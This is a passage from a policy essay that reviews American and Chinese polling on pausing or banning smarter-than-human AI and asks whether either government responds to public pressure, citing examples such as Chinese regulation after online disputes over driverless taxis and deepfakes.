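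In the nearest American result, an AI Policy Institute poll listed by the campaign group PauseAI, 49% supported an international treaty banning smarter-than-human AI, 20% opposed it, and nearly a third took neither side. PauseAI also lists a poll result showing 70% support for preventing AI from quickly reaching superhuman capabilities, so making a restriction international doesn't automatically attract more people. The treaty ban is also the stricter proposal, and some respondents may doubt that other countries would obey it.

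The AI Policy Institute's 2026 survey found that 55% of respondents favoured coordinating with allies on AI standards and 26% opposed it. Few Americans would count China as an ally, so this result shows little about support for a deal with Beijing.

The survey of Chinese students comes closest to measuring support for a joint pause, because it asked about a worldwide one, which 35% supported. Pollsters could test the idea properly by asking people in each country whether their country should stop training more powerful AI if the other agreed to stop too and inspectors could check. Repeating the question without the inspectors would show how much of the opposition comes from distrust.

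### Whether either government listens

The best evidence that American opinion doesn't matter is how little it has changed. Large majorities have wanted slower AI development since at least 2023, when Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that ordinary people seemed much more cautious than the elite. In July 2026 Donald Trump was still promising to win, according to *More Americans think China is world leader in AI, new survey reveals* (Seth, 2026). He later agreed on voluntary safety measures with about twenty technology executives, but these brought no new binding federal rules. According to the Los Angeles Times, 67% of Americans disapprove of his handling of AI.

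Trump may instead be responding to his own voters, who Goddard reports were particularly likely to prioritise keeping ahead of other countries. But The Blaze reports that 44% of people who voted for him in 2024 favoured a pause and 40% favoured continued development, so he is slightly at odds with his own side on this question too.

Elections could still force a change. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* reports that Politico described its results as signs of a "tech-skeptical realignment" before the midterm and presidential elections. The article also describes Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser on the far right, both calling for a stronger response to AI at a forum in Washington. But these polls don't show how many people would change their vote over AI. Three quarters of voters told the AI Policy Institute that AI will become a more important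 political issue, but that is as much a prediction about other people as a statement of their own priorities.

In China, there is better evidence that public anger has changed AI policy. Besides the dispute over driverless taxis in Wuhan, Sheehan gives two earlier cases: a magazine story that spread online influenced China's first AI regulation, and arguments over face-swapping apps first drew the party's attention to deepfakes. He thinks this happens because a government that closely censors the internet also learns what people online are angry about.

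A government can respond to public anger about AI without slowing AI down. The plan to spread AI through the Chinese economy calls for assessments of the risk to employment, but its main purpose is still to get more companies to use AI. Sheehan also writes that after ChatGPT's release, China's leaders worried about catching up and the internet regulator became more accommodating to companies. He attributes that change to the leaders rather than to public demand.

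All three of his cases concern things people could see, such as a driverless taxi or a faked video of someone's face. He gives no example of a policy that changed because the public feared losing control of AI. Chinese officials began warning about loss of control without any visible public pressure, so they might also agree to a halt without it. Public pressure would be more likely after a halt, if people lost jobs because of it or it held back services they had come to rely on.
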